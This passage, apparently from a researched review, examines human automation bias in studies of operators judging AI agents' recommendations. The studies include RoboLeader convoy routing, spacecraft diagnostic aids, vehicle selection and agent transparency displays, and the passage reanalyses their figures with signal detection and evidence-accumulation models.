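An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored 12. In the second experiment, the no-reason group scored only 1.2 points higher than that. Nine of the experiment's 60 participants scored 9 or lower, so they would have done better by always accepting. Wright concludes that the operator's information has "a profound effect on the proper use of the agent". The effect was large, but the scores do not show that operators used the agent more properly.

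Some of the published averages disagree. The table takes its wrong rejections and total scores from the part of the 2017 technical report that compares the two experiments. An earlier chapter of that report gives 0.85, 1.10 and 0.75 wrong rejections for the three groups in the first experiment, and a total of 15.7 for the group that got reasons. Some figures in Wright and colleagues' 2016 conference paper on the first experiment also differ slightly. The discrepancies matter little except for the group that saw the report's age, where the lower figure is less than half the higher one.

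### Were operators better judges?

Signal detection theory can show whether operators got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or just became more inclined to reject them all. Wright and colleagues used it to analyze the search for armed people but not the route decisions. Their group averages are enough for a rough calculation for the route decisions.

The theory assumes that the operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is. Good recommendations tend to seem sounder than bad ones, but some bad ones seem sounder than some good ones. The operator accepts any recommendation whose impression is above some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad recommendations, and acceptance tendency describes where the operator sets the cut-off.

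Both measures use a function called *z*, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For 50 percent, *z* is 0. For 84 percent it is about 1, and for 16 percent about −1. The formulas are:

discrimination = *z*(share of good recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of bad recommendations accepted)

acceptance tendency = −½ × [*z*(share of good recommendations accepted) + *z*(share of bad recommendations accepted)]

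The second formula has a minus sign, so a negative result means the operator leans towards accepting, and a positive result means the operator leans towards rejecting.

In the first experiment, the no-reason group accepted 11.25 of the 12 good recommendations (94 percent, *z* = 1.53) and 3.25 of the 6 bad ones (54 percent, *z* = 0.10). Discrimination was therefore 1.53 − 0.10 = 1.43, and acceptance tendency was −½ × (1.53 + 0.10), or about −0.82. The values in the other rows come from the same calculations.

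| | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Discrimination | Acceptance tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reason | 94% | 54% | 1.43 | −0.82 |
| Experiment 1, reason | 92% | 19% | 2.30 | −0.27 |
| Experiment 1, reason and age | 94–97% | 44% | 1.7–2.1 | −0.7 to −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, no reason | 69% | 17% | 1.46 | +0.24 |
| Experiment 2, reason | 68% | 15% | 1.51 | +0.28 |
| Experiment 2, reason and age | 74% | 25% | 1.32 | +0.01 |

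Discrimination, the ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, was almost the same in the two no-reason groups, at 1.43 and 1.46. An operator at that level with no lean towards accepting or rejecting would judge about 76 percent of each kind correctly. With the extra facts, operators leaned mildly towards rejecting the agent's recommendations instead of strongly towards accepting them, but they were no better at picking out the wrong ones.

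With only twenty people in each group, the near-perfect match is partly luck. Given how much scores varied, the true difference in discrimination between the no-reason groups could be as large as about 0.7 in either direction, so the extra icons may have moderately helped or harmed judgment. The change in acceptance tendency is much more certain, at about 1.06 with a margin of error of about 0.4.

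Averages also hide differences between people. In the first experiment, the no-reason group accepted bad recommendations 65 times. Six people who accepted every bad recommendation accounted for 36 of those, and the other fourteen people averaged about two each. If those six also accepted every good recommendation, the other fourteen had a discrimination of about 1.7. Combining people with very different habits can make a group look worse at telling good recommendations from bad than most of its members are. The second experiment has the same problem, since some people rejected no good recommendations and others rejected as many as nine.

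The first no-reason group accepted 94 percent of the good recommendations, whereas guessing would have led it to accept about half. Its members were therefore not simply guessing, although Wright and colleagues describe their performance on bad recommendations as no better than chance because half of them accepted more than three of the six.

### Why operators turned against the detour

Participants in the first experiment saw little risk in wrongly accepting a detour, because they believed it was at least as safe as the original road. In the second experiment, operators could see possible hazards on the detour, and taking it unnecessarily might lead the convoy into one.

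A greater readiness to reject may therefore have been partly sensible once the detour looked dangerous. Under the override rule, the average operator in the first no-reason group behaved as if a wrong rejection were about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong acceptance, while the average operator in the second behaved as if a wrong acceptance were about 2.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The experiment did not set a penalty for each mistake, so nobody can say how large the change should have been.

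Wright and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, based on research by the psychologist Eldar Shafir on choosing and rejecting. People deciding whether to reject an option look for reasons to reject it, and they can find more reasons when they have more information about it. Convoy operators were deciding whether to reject RoboLeader's detour, and in the second experiment they had two facts about the detour but only one about the planned road. The researchers acknowledge that this made the comparison unequal and that the low number of wrong acceptances is not very informative by itself.

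Showing operators one fact about each road and asking them to choose between the roads would remove much of this imbalance. The researchers also point out that participants in the first experiment had no information about the detour. The comparison is therefore between some information and none, so it cannot show how more information affects operators who already have some.

It is also unclear whether the operators lacked the information they needed. According to Wright and colleagues, participants in both experiments received enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader's help. An operator who remembered command's message that the fog had cleared could reject the detour without knowing anything about it. The extra icons may have given that operator another reason to worry about the detour without adding any useful information.

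The information view predicts that people will judge better once they get the facts they are missing. If command's messages had already settled the question, operators who accepted bad detours were not, strictly speaking, missing facts, so the experiment is a weaker test of that view. These operators may have missed a message, forgotten it, or suspected that RoboLeader had more information. Icons on another road have little bearing on any of these problems.

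The results are also hard to explain with the distance view. RoboLeader had the same authority in both experiments, and operators in both had only to approve or reject its route. If that role made people passive, operators in the second experiment should also have leaned towards accepting. They leaned slightly towards rejecting, so a few icons on a map were apparently enough to overcome any passivity the role produces.

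Operators did seem to understand more in the second experiment. After each decision, command asked them why they were on their current route, and they ticked every reason that applied. The no-reason group averaged 14.8 points on these questions, compared with 10.9 in the first experiment. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because the second experiment had more hazards to tick. Some people in it scored 24 or 25, while nobody in the first scored above 18.

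The two experiments also used different people, who were not randomly assigned between them. The no-reason group in the second experiment rated its attentional control lower than its counterpart in the first (56 compared with 63 on a scale from 20 to 80) and had a lower average on the complacency questionnaire (35.0 compared with 38.5). Lower attentional control might have made the group worse at the task, and lower complacency might have made it less inclined to accept recommendations. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the fivefold increase in wrong rejections, but together or separately they could hide a modest change in discrimination.

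### What a short reason added

Giving people reasons had a very different effect from showing them extra icons. In the first experiment, people who got a reason accepted 1.14 bad recommendations on average, about a third as many as people who got none. They rejected only slightly more good ones. Their discrimination was about 2.3, compared with 1.43 for people who got no reason. An operator with a score of 2.3 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would judge about 87 percent of both good and bad recommendations correctly.

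This result holds whichever of the published averages is right. With the higher figures for wrong rejections, the values for the two groups are about 2.2 and 1.4. Nine of the twenty people who got reasons made no wrong acceptances, compared with two of the twenty who got no reasons. The improvement in total score was less certain and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The reason RoboLeader gave added very little information. If the reason was "dense fog", the map already showed an icon for dense fog. Even so, giving the reason helped. On the information view, this could be because the reason made it unlikely that RoboLeader had found some other danger.

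Another explanation, consistent with the attention view, is that seeing the word "fog" at the right moment reminded the operator of a message that had arrived from command minutes earlier. If so, reasons work as a memory aid, and a reminder to check command's latest report might work just as well. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because the same words served as both RoboLeader's reason and the reminder.

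Wright and colleagues think that reasons kept operators engaged and critical, and the trust ratings are consistent with that. After the missions, participants rated their trust in RoboLeader on a scale from 12 to 84. In the first experiment, the average was 58.6 without reasons, 54.4 with a reason, and 61.6 with a reason and the report's age. The group given only a reason performed best and trusted the agent least, although the difference in trust between that group and the no-reason group could be due to chance.

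In the second experiment, average trust was lower, between 51 and 52 in all three groups, and operators rejected far more recommendations than those in the first experiment. Lower trust had gone with better judgment when operators in the first experiment got reasons, but it did not in the second, so low trust is a poor sign that an operator is checking recommendations well.

Reasons made almost no difference in the second experiment, where discrimination was 1.46 without them and 1.51 with them. The extra icons may have already prompted operators to think about the routes, leaving little for reasons to add. But discrimination was still well below the 2.3 that operators reached in the first experiment with one hazard and a short reason, so there was room for improvement.

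More likely, the decision had become harder. Operators in the first experiment had to match one reason with one report, while those in the second saw several hazards and ratings spread over two roads, although the report from command was still the most useful evidence. Wright and colleagues found that participants with a smaller working memory, measured by how well they could remember letters while judging sentences, accepted more bad recommendations in the second experiment. The relationship was weak, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation, but it fits the idea that people struggled to combine the facts.

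### Why knowing the report's age may have hurt

The third group in the first experiment had everything the second group had, plus the number of hours since RoboLeader received its information. Despite this extra information, its members accepted 2.65 bad recommendations on average, more than twice as many as members of the second group, who got only the reason.

Wright and colleagues had hoped that showing the report's age would encourage operators to question the information. They told participants what the age meant, but not how to use it. Suppose RoboLeader recommends a detour because of an hour-old report of fog. An operator who remembers that command has since reported clear skies can dismiss the recommendation. Another may consider an hour-old report recent and trust it more. The researchers suspect that this ambiguity led people to defer to the agent.

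They also looked for an explanation in participants' eye-tracking data. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in pupil size, how many times their gaze settled on something, or how long it stayed there.

In a follow-up analysis, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined where on the screen people had looked. From this and people's decisions, they concluded that the two groups that accepted the most bad recommendations did so for different reasons. People who were given no reason for the recommendations were probably complacent, while those who saw the report's age were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and had trouble using it.

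If that is right, a count of wrong acceptances combines two different problems. Someone who barely looks at the evidence needs a reason to look, while someone who looks and gets confused needs a simpler display. Gaze data can help distinguish the two, but can't show how people interpreted what they saw. The researchers also used the decisions to reach their conclusion, so the eye movements are not fully independent evidence.

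Other results from the same group are hard to explain by overload. On the workload questionnaire, people who saw the report's age rated time pressure at an average of 46 out of 100, compared with 62 for people who got only a reason. They also reported less frustration, 34 compared with 49. Neither difference met the study's strict threshold for these comparisons, but overload would normally raise both ratings. The group also did better on questions about passing vehicles and bystanders, which suggests that its members had attention to spare or had moved it away from the route.

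Wright, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016) that the ambiguous information increased effort and led to more complacent behavior. In the later technical report, however, average effort ratings were 76 when the agent gave no reasons, 71 when it gave a reason, and 72 when it also gave the age of the information. The one-point rise from 71 to 72 is weak evidence that adding the age made people work harder.

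The report's age did not confuse everyone. Twelve people in the first experiment got all eighteen decisions right, and six of them were in the group that saw the age. In the second experiment, three of the four perfect scorers saw it. Some operators evidently ignored the age or found a good use for it, while others in the same group accepted most of the bad recommendations. Differences in how people interpreted the age may have mattered more than its presence, and a sentence of instruction might have removed much of the harm.

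In the second experiment, the group that saw the report's age accepted bad recommendations most often, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This group also spotted about 40 armed people on average, compared with 48 for the group that got only reasons, a difference just short of statistical significance. If it is real, the longer messages took attention away from another task, an effect that can't be seen by counting only good and bad route decisions.

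### What quick and slow decisions show

Wright and colleagues also treated decision time as a possible sign of complacency. The table shows average decision times, in seconds, at the points where RoboLeader was wrong.

| | Right rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reason | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Experiment 1, reason | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Experiment 1, reason and age | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Experiment 2, no reason | 10.8 | 12.2 |
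| Experiment 2, reason | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| Experiment 2, reason and age | 12.5 | 12.4 |

In the first experiment, people who got reasons accepted the fewest bad recommendations, but when they did accept one they took less time, 6.1 seconds compared with 8.0 seconds for people without reasons. Quick acceptance may be a sign of complacency, and Wright and colleagues consider that the shorter time might show less deliberation. But a reason can also make a decision easier. An operator who had forgotten command's message might read "dense fog", find it convincing and accept at once.

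In the second experiment, people who received reasons took about three seconds longer when they wrongly accepted a recommendation than when they rightly rejected one. The researchers interpret this as a sign of honest errors of judgment. That is plausible, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only twelve people in the group had wrongly accepted any recommendations.

Across all eighteen recommendations, people in both experiments took longer on average over the decisions they got wrong. Difficult decisions take longer and are more likely to go wrong, whether or not the operator is careful. Decision time would be a better guide to how careful operators are if the recommendations were equally hard and the messages equally long. In the second experiment, the messages that gave reasons were much longer, so part of the extra time was spent reading.

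Comparing the groups that were given no reasons avoids the problem of message length, but the result depends on whether right rejections and wrong acceptances are analysed together. Wright and colleagues analysed them separately and found no significant difference in decision time between the two experiments. They suggest that the additional facts may have encouraged complacency, since people had more to consider but apparently spent no more time on it. For all the bad recommendations together, however, the group in the second experiment took 11.1 seconds and the group in the first took 7.6, a clear difference. Separating the decisions left fewer people in each comparison, which made the same slowdown harder to detect.

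The report also contains two sets of overall times for bad recommendations in the first experiment, one from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds and the other from 7.2 to 7.9. Only the second can be an average of the times in the table, which are all above six seconds. The shorter times may be counted from when the operator clicked "acknowledge" instead of from when RoboLeader's message appeared.

### Complacent people who rejected too much

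In the first experiment, people's scores on the complacency questionnaire did not predict how many bad recommendations they rejected. In the second, people with high scores, who should be more inclined to rely on machines, accepted more of the bad recommendations. But they also rejected more of the good ones and reported less trust in RoboLeader.

People who relied too much on the agent would have accepted bad detours more often and rejected good ones less often. The high scorers made both mistakes more often, which suggests they were worse at telling good detours from bad. The questionnaire therefore did not simply measure readiness to go along with a machine in these participants. Wright and colleagues suggest that the low scorers were more willing to engage with the agent or had a more accurate sense of when to trust it. Either would help an operator catch bad detours and accept good ones.

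## Do operators accept bad recommendations with the evidence in front of them?

RoboLeader's logs record which detours operators accepted, but not whether the operators had first read and understood command's message. Psychologists in Berlin used a task in which participants had to click on each piece of evidence to see it. The computer therefore recorded everything they had looked up before accepting or rejecting a recommendation, though not whether they had understood it. Many of those who accepted a wrong recommendation had already looked up everything they needed to reject it.

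### Checking everything and still accepting

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report two experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system controls cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure until a part breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. Before ordering a repair, participants can check the diagnosis by clicking tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses, but for the most complex faults participants also have to adjust the system and watch how it responds. Meanwhile, they have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

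In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on diagnosing faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid. The other 42 had one, and the researchers warned them that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed eighteen faults correctly and then got one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 people who had the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. Without the aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for someone with this training. At the unaided error rate, about three of the 42 would have misdiagnosed it.

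Of the eighteen who accepted the wrong diagnosis, eleven had looked up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The people who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who accepted it spent no longer per reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the person goes through the usual checks but no longer takes in the results.

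The second experiment tested this idea with 88 students and ended with another wrong diagnosis. As soon as participants accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and they had to report which readings they had checked and what those readings had shown.

Eleven people accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and five of them had checked everything. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted its diagnosis. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

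The three participants would have seen a normal nitrogen flow if the aid had been right. They may have glanced at the number and assumed it was as expected, or read it correctly and misremembered it after deciding. The questions came too late to tell which happened, and five people are too few to show how common either error is.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first described this experiment in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*. They distinguish three ways operators come to accept a wrong recommendation: checking too little, checking without taking in the results, and noticing the contradiction but giving it too little weight. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Most participants in that experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis, usually after checking too little.

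| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Share of these who had checked everything needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 people | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 people | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 people | 5 of 11 |

Checking can still be useful despite the results in the last column. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants looked up about 94 percent of the necessary readings even when the aid was right. With checking that common, many of the people who made mistakes would have checked everything too. Checking varied more in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, and it mattered a great deal there. While the aid was still working properly, people who later caught its error looked up 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

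### What this means for the three explanations

People who checked everything and still made mistakes had the information they needed, because the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis and the participants had learned how to interpret them.

The attention view explains this better, if attention means more than where someone looks. In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, an operator can look at the evidence without taking it in. If this is common, a log of clicks or eye movements will overestimate how well operators check. Measuring the time spent on each reading, or asking operators what the reading showed, would be better.

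The first experiment is also a small test of the distance view, because the aid came in three versions. One gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the repair once the participant approved. Of the fourteen people using each version, six, seven and five respectively accepted the wrong diagnosis. People with the most automated version approved diagnoses faster and skipped more of the extra steps needed to check the most complex faults. They were slightly less thorough, as the distance view predicts, but they did not accept the wrong diagnosis more often. With fourteen people per version, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

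### What an earlier failure changed

In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave all participants a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 who had seen it fail earlier accepted the diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

Among participants who worked through the longer sessions, one early failure by the aid sharply reduced their trust in it. Trust recovered slowly over the next twenty correct diagnoses, but these participants kept looking up about 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for people who had not seen the aid fail. The two groups differed much more in how often they accepted wrong diagnoses, so the early failure may also have led people to read more attentively.

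A longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. Six of 44 people accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after twenty. If trouble-free experience steadily made people careless, more of them should have accepted it after twenty. But the sessions lasted at most two hours, and carelessness may take weeks or months to develop on the job.

The effect of training also depends on the kind of failure. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their participants with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. When the aid first missed a fault in the later test, 18 percent of this group overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard that the aid could fail. The two groups did about equally well on the second missed fault, since everyone had by then experienced one. But the training did not make people less likely to accept a wrong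 diagnosis.

Earlier work in the same laboratory found the opposite pattern. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Participants evidently learned to distrust one function of the aid but not the rest. An operator who has seen a mediator agent overlook hazards may therefore watch the map more carefully but not check the agent's detours any better.

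### Choosing vehicles with and without a recommendation

If a recommendation makes people process the evidence less carefully, a designer could show them the evidence and leave out the recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students. On each of 120 missions, participants had up to a minute to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as traffic along a route could alter a vehicle's figures.

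Every participant did sixty missions with a recommendation and sixty without. A third of the participants had only the map and the basic figures. The others also saw bar graphs of the system's scores for each vehicle, and one group saw how it had calculated them. These calculations were sometimes wrong because the system had overlooked a condition or misjudged its effect. Some errors led it to recommend the worse vehicle, which happened on 17.5 percent of missions, while others were too small to change the recommendation. After each choice, participants who had the graphs were given three seconds to say whether the graphs were accurate.

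| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Judged correctly whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have chosen the better vehicle 82.5 percent of the time. Participants chose it slightly more often than that on their own, and more often still with the system's advice, so they were not simply accepting all of it.

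The recommendations made participants slightly worse at judging the information, by one percentage point, or less than one extra mistake in sixty missions. The score also counts accurate information that participants called false, so the drop may not come entirely from overlooked errors. The drop is consistent with the workload ratings. When participants decided without a recommendation, those with graphs reported a higher workload than those without graphs, but with a recommendation there was no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues think participants examined the graphs more closely when they had no recommendation to rely on.

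Closer examination did not lead to better choices. The researchers had predicted that the graphs would help most when participants had to decide for themselves, but the graphs appeared to help more when participants received recommendations. With recommendations, participants who had graphs chose correctly 91 percent of the time, significantly more often than those without graphs. Without recommendations, participants who had graphs chose correctly 86 percent of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two effects was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that graphs help only with a recommendation.

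Removing the recommendations from this task would make participants slightly more vigilant but somewhat slower and less accurate. The trade-off could be different for a robot team. Participants had no other task and learned after every mission whether they and the system had been right, whereas a convoy operator has other tasks and may not get that feedback.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person follows the machine even after attending to that evidence.

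Under one definition of automation bias, evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right training could recognize the contradiction with reasonable effort. An operator whose workload makes checking impossible is therefore not biased, even if the evidence is on the screen. It would then make more sense to blame whoever set the workload.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence, because the operator should have looked, and failing to look in a dangerous setting exposes other people to avoidable harm. Strong bias is a different failing, because the operator has looked but lets the machine's judgment replace their own. A person is asked to approve life-and-death decisions so that someone judges each case on its merits. An operator who accepts a recommendation against the evidence because the system is usually right has not done that. Jovchevski and colleagues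 even consider such an error more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to act alone.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in a machine is excessive depends on how well the machine performs, not on how confident the person feels. They are answering the objection that strong bias may just be sensible deference by people who are unsure of their own judgment. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't sure, and an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data included few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but defers to it because it has usually been right. His lack of confidence does not excuse ignoring this specific reason to distrust the system.

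The loan officer is a convincing example, but the reply works less well for cases without such a warning sign. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI's help. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as strong automation bias, but the same willingness to defer may have produced the 29 improvements. Experts who cannot tell in advance which of the AI's estimates are better than their own can only decide how much to trust the AI in general. The near-even split suggests that deferring did not help much overall, but it does not show that each of the 38 decisions was unreasonable.

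The four people in Berlin who checked everything but could not report what they had seen do not fit either category well. They consulted the evidence, so they were not negligent in the ordinary sense, but they apparently didn't know that it contradicted the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that people may neglect evidence even while attending to it, and they count merely registering the evidence as a form of engagement. Assigning blame from a log is therefore risky, because an investigator who saw only the clicks might conclude that these four had knowingly deferred to the machine, when they had probably stopped concentrating.

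### Discounting the evidence

Operators who notice that the evidence contradicts the machine's advice might still trust the advice more than the evidence warrants. If so, they should be able to say afterwards what the evidence showed, as one participant in Berlin could. They should also accept fewer wrong recommendations if they learn that the machine is unreliable in similar cases or that the contrary evidence is certain.

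A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, comes close to a direct test. Participants studied another player's record, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves, with or without advice. Among those who had judged the other player very likely not to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Participants had already formed their own view, so the lack of one cannot explain why they followed the AI. But nobody can be sure what another player will do, so deferring to advice is easier to justify here than when the evidence is a nitrogen reading.

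Mammograms also leave room for doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with both the image and a suggestion they believed came from an AI in front of them. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The gap in accuracy reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. It doesn't show whether the radiologists saw the signs and dismissed them or never noticed them.

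### Inhibiting the dissenting choice

Advice might also affect the choice directly, by making it harder to settle on the answer that contradicts the advice. This idea comes from a computational model that Strickland and colleagues developed to explain how people use automated decision aids. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, air traffic controllers use such aids, which warn them when two aircraft might come too close.

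In an evidence accumulation model, each possible answer gathers support over time, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. In the simplest version:

response time = time to see and respond + (distance to the threshold ÷ rate of accumulation)

Leaving aside the time needed to see and respond, suppose an operator chooses whichever answer's support reaches 100 units first. The evidence favors rejecting a detour, so support for rejecting grows by 50 units a second and support for accepting by 40. The operator rejects the detour after 2 seconds, because support for accepting would take 2.5 seconds to reach 100. A recommendation to accept could reverse this in two ways. It could speed up support for accepting to 55 units a second, so that the operator accepts after 1.8 seconds, or slow support for rejecting to 35 units a second, so that the operator accepts after 2.5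 seconds. The operator wrongly accepts in both cases, but the response times differ, so researchers can estimate which process is at work by fitting the model to many choices and response times.

Gegoff and colleagues report that the model by Strickland and colleagues points to the second process, in which people inhibit decisions that disagree with the advice. This leaves the operator some protection, because slowing the rejection cannot push acceptance over its threshold. The operator still needs some support for accepting from the situation itself. Strong contrary evidence can also still lead the operator to reject the advice. For example, if the advice slows the growth of support for rejecting from 80 units a second to 65, the operator still rejects the detour, but after 1.5 seconds instead of 1.25.

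Inhibition therefore predicts that people who correctly reject bad advice will take longer than people who reach the same answer without advice, and that people will wrongly accept advice more often when the evidence is weak or mixed than when it is clear. The participants in Berlin who caught the aid's error did slow down on each reading, but they may have been rechecking something that looked odd. Inhibition doesn't explain why the others misreported the nitrogen flow, because it affects what people choose and should leave them able to say what they saw.

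People may also let an aid trigger their responses more autonomously, as well as treating it as an advisor. Strickland, Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a model to examine how far people did each with an aid for detecting aircraft conflicts, and varied the aid's reliability. People were more accurate with the aid than without it when it was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

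It is less clear whether machines have a special influence on this process. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people accumulated support for agreeing or disagreeing with advice on medical cases at the same rate whether the advice came from an AI or a human. But in the trust game, only the AI's advice changed people's decisions. If the medical result is typical, some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to go along with advice.

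### Shifting responsibility

An operator may also know that a recommendation is probably wrong and accept it because someone else will then be answerable for the result. If operators accept wrong recommendations to avoid blame, they should do so less often when they have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, and more often when overruling the agent requires a written justification. They should also be able to recall the contrary evidence and explain their choice, at least in private.

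Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Skitka and others in which people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy. Being accountable for a separate tracking task did not reduce errors. But accountability also encourages people to check more carefully, so these results fit the attention view equally well.

Evidence from other professions is more specific. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues mention, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict future behavior, but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. US doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may attract attention as overprescribers and even lose their licenses. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count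 this as automation bias, because the judges, lawyers and doctors are responding to institutional pressure and may not trust the machine at all.

A convoy operator who expects a reprimand for wrongly overruling RoboLeader, but not for wrongly following it, also has a reason to accept detours that command's own messages show to be unnecessary. An experimenter could test this by varying who is answerable for each kind of mistake and, as Manzey and colleagues did, stopping the mission after a decision to ask what the operator knew.

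## Do explanations help operators catch the agent's errors?

Operators who overlook or discount contrary evidence might do better if the agent showed how it reached its recommendation. Supporters of the distance view hope reading the agent's reasons will re-engage operators in the decision, while supporters of the information view hope it will give them information they lacked.

If explanations help operators catch the agent's errors, operators should reject more of its bad recommendations. But an explanation can also improve their overall score by leading them to accept more good ones, so researchers have to count bad recommendations rejected and good ones accepted separately. In the first convoy experiment, a short reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds, while in the second, reasons made almost no difference.

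### Defending a base with air, ground and sea vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues studied an agent that proposed plans for defending a military base with several kinds of unmanned vehicle (*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, 2016). The agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Before each mission, participants received four messages, such as patrol reports or vehicle updates, two of which were relevant to choosing between the plans.

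The simplest display showed only the plans. A second version added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. A third also showed the agent's uncertainty by fading the relevant wedge or vehicle icon and adding a sentence, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

According to Bhaskara, participants accepted about 76 percent of the good recommendations when they saw only the plans, 87 percent when they also saw reasons, and 89 percent when they saw the uncertainty as well. The last increase was too small to count as a difference. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that participants also rejected more of the bad recommendations as the display became more transparent. Their workload did not change.

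*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defense task. Even the simplest display included the agent's reasons. A fuller one added a forecast of each plan's outcome, and the fullest also listed the agent's uncertainties and the assumptions it made in their place. In one example, the length of a search was unknown, and the agent assumed it would be short.

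Participants made more correct decisions with the fuller displays, but took longer to make them. In an early report of the results from 2016, participants correctly accepted the agent's recommendations least often with reasons alone and most often with the fullest display. Bhaskara points out that the report did not give the statistics needed to tell whether this difference was due to chance. Participants also found the system less usable when it stated its uncertainty, whereas Mercado and colleagues had found the opposite.

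These two experiments are among the most favorable evidence for explanations, because people seem to have improved at both rejecting bad plans and accepting good ones. Later experiments on a similar choice found only half of that improvement.

### What an operator sees when the agent is wrong

The later experiments, from the University of Western Australia, use much the same task as that laboratory's comparison of vehicle choices with and without a recommendation. An agent called the Recommender suggests one of the two vehicles. The map shows every condition that affects a vehicle, so participants can work out the right answer themselves.

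Suppose a vehicle would normally take 30 minutes to arrive, but a storm on its path adds 14, for a total of 44. If the Recommender wrongly adds only 10, its graph shows 40. A less detailed display shows only this total, so the operator has to redo the sum to find the mistake. A more detailed display also shows a storm symbol and the number 10 with the bar, so the operator can compare that number with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender overlooked the storm altogether, the symbol is missing.

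*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared these two displays in an experiment with 193 people. Each person used one of the displays for 120 missions. The Recommender's information was accurate on 65 percent of missions for half of the participants and on 90 percent for the other half. Participants also had to judge whether the information was accurate.

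| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

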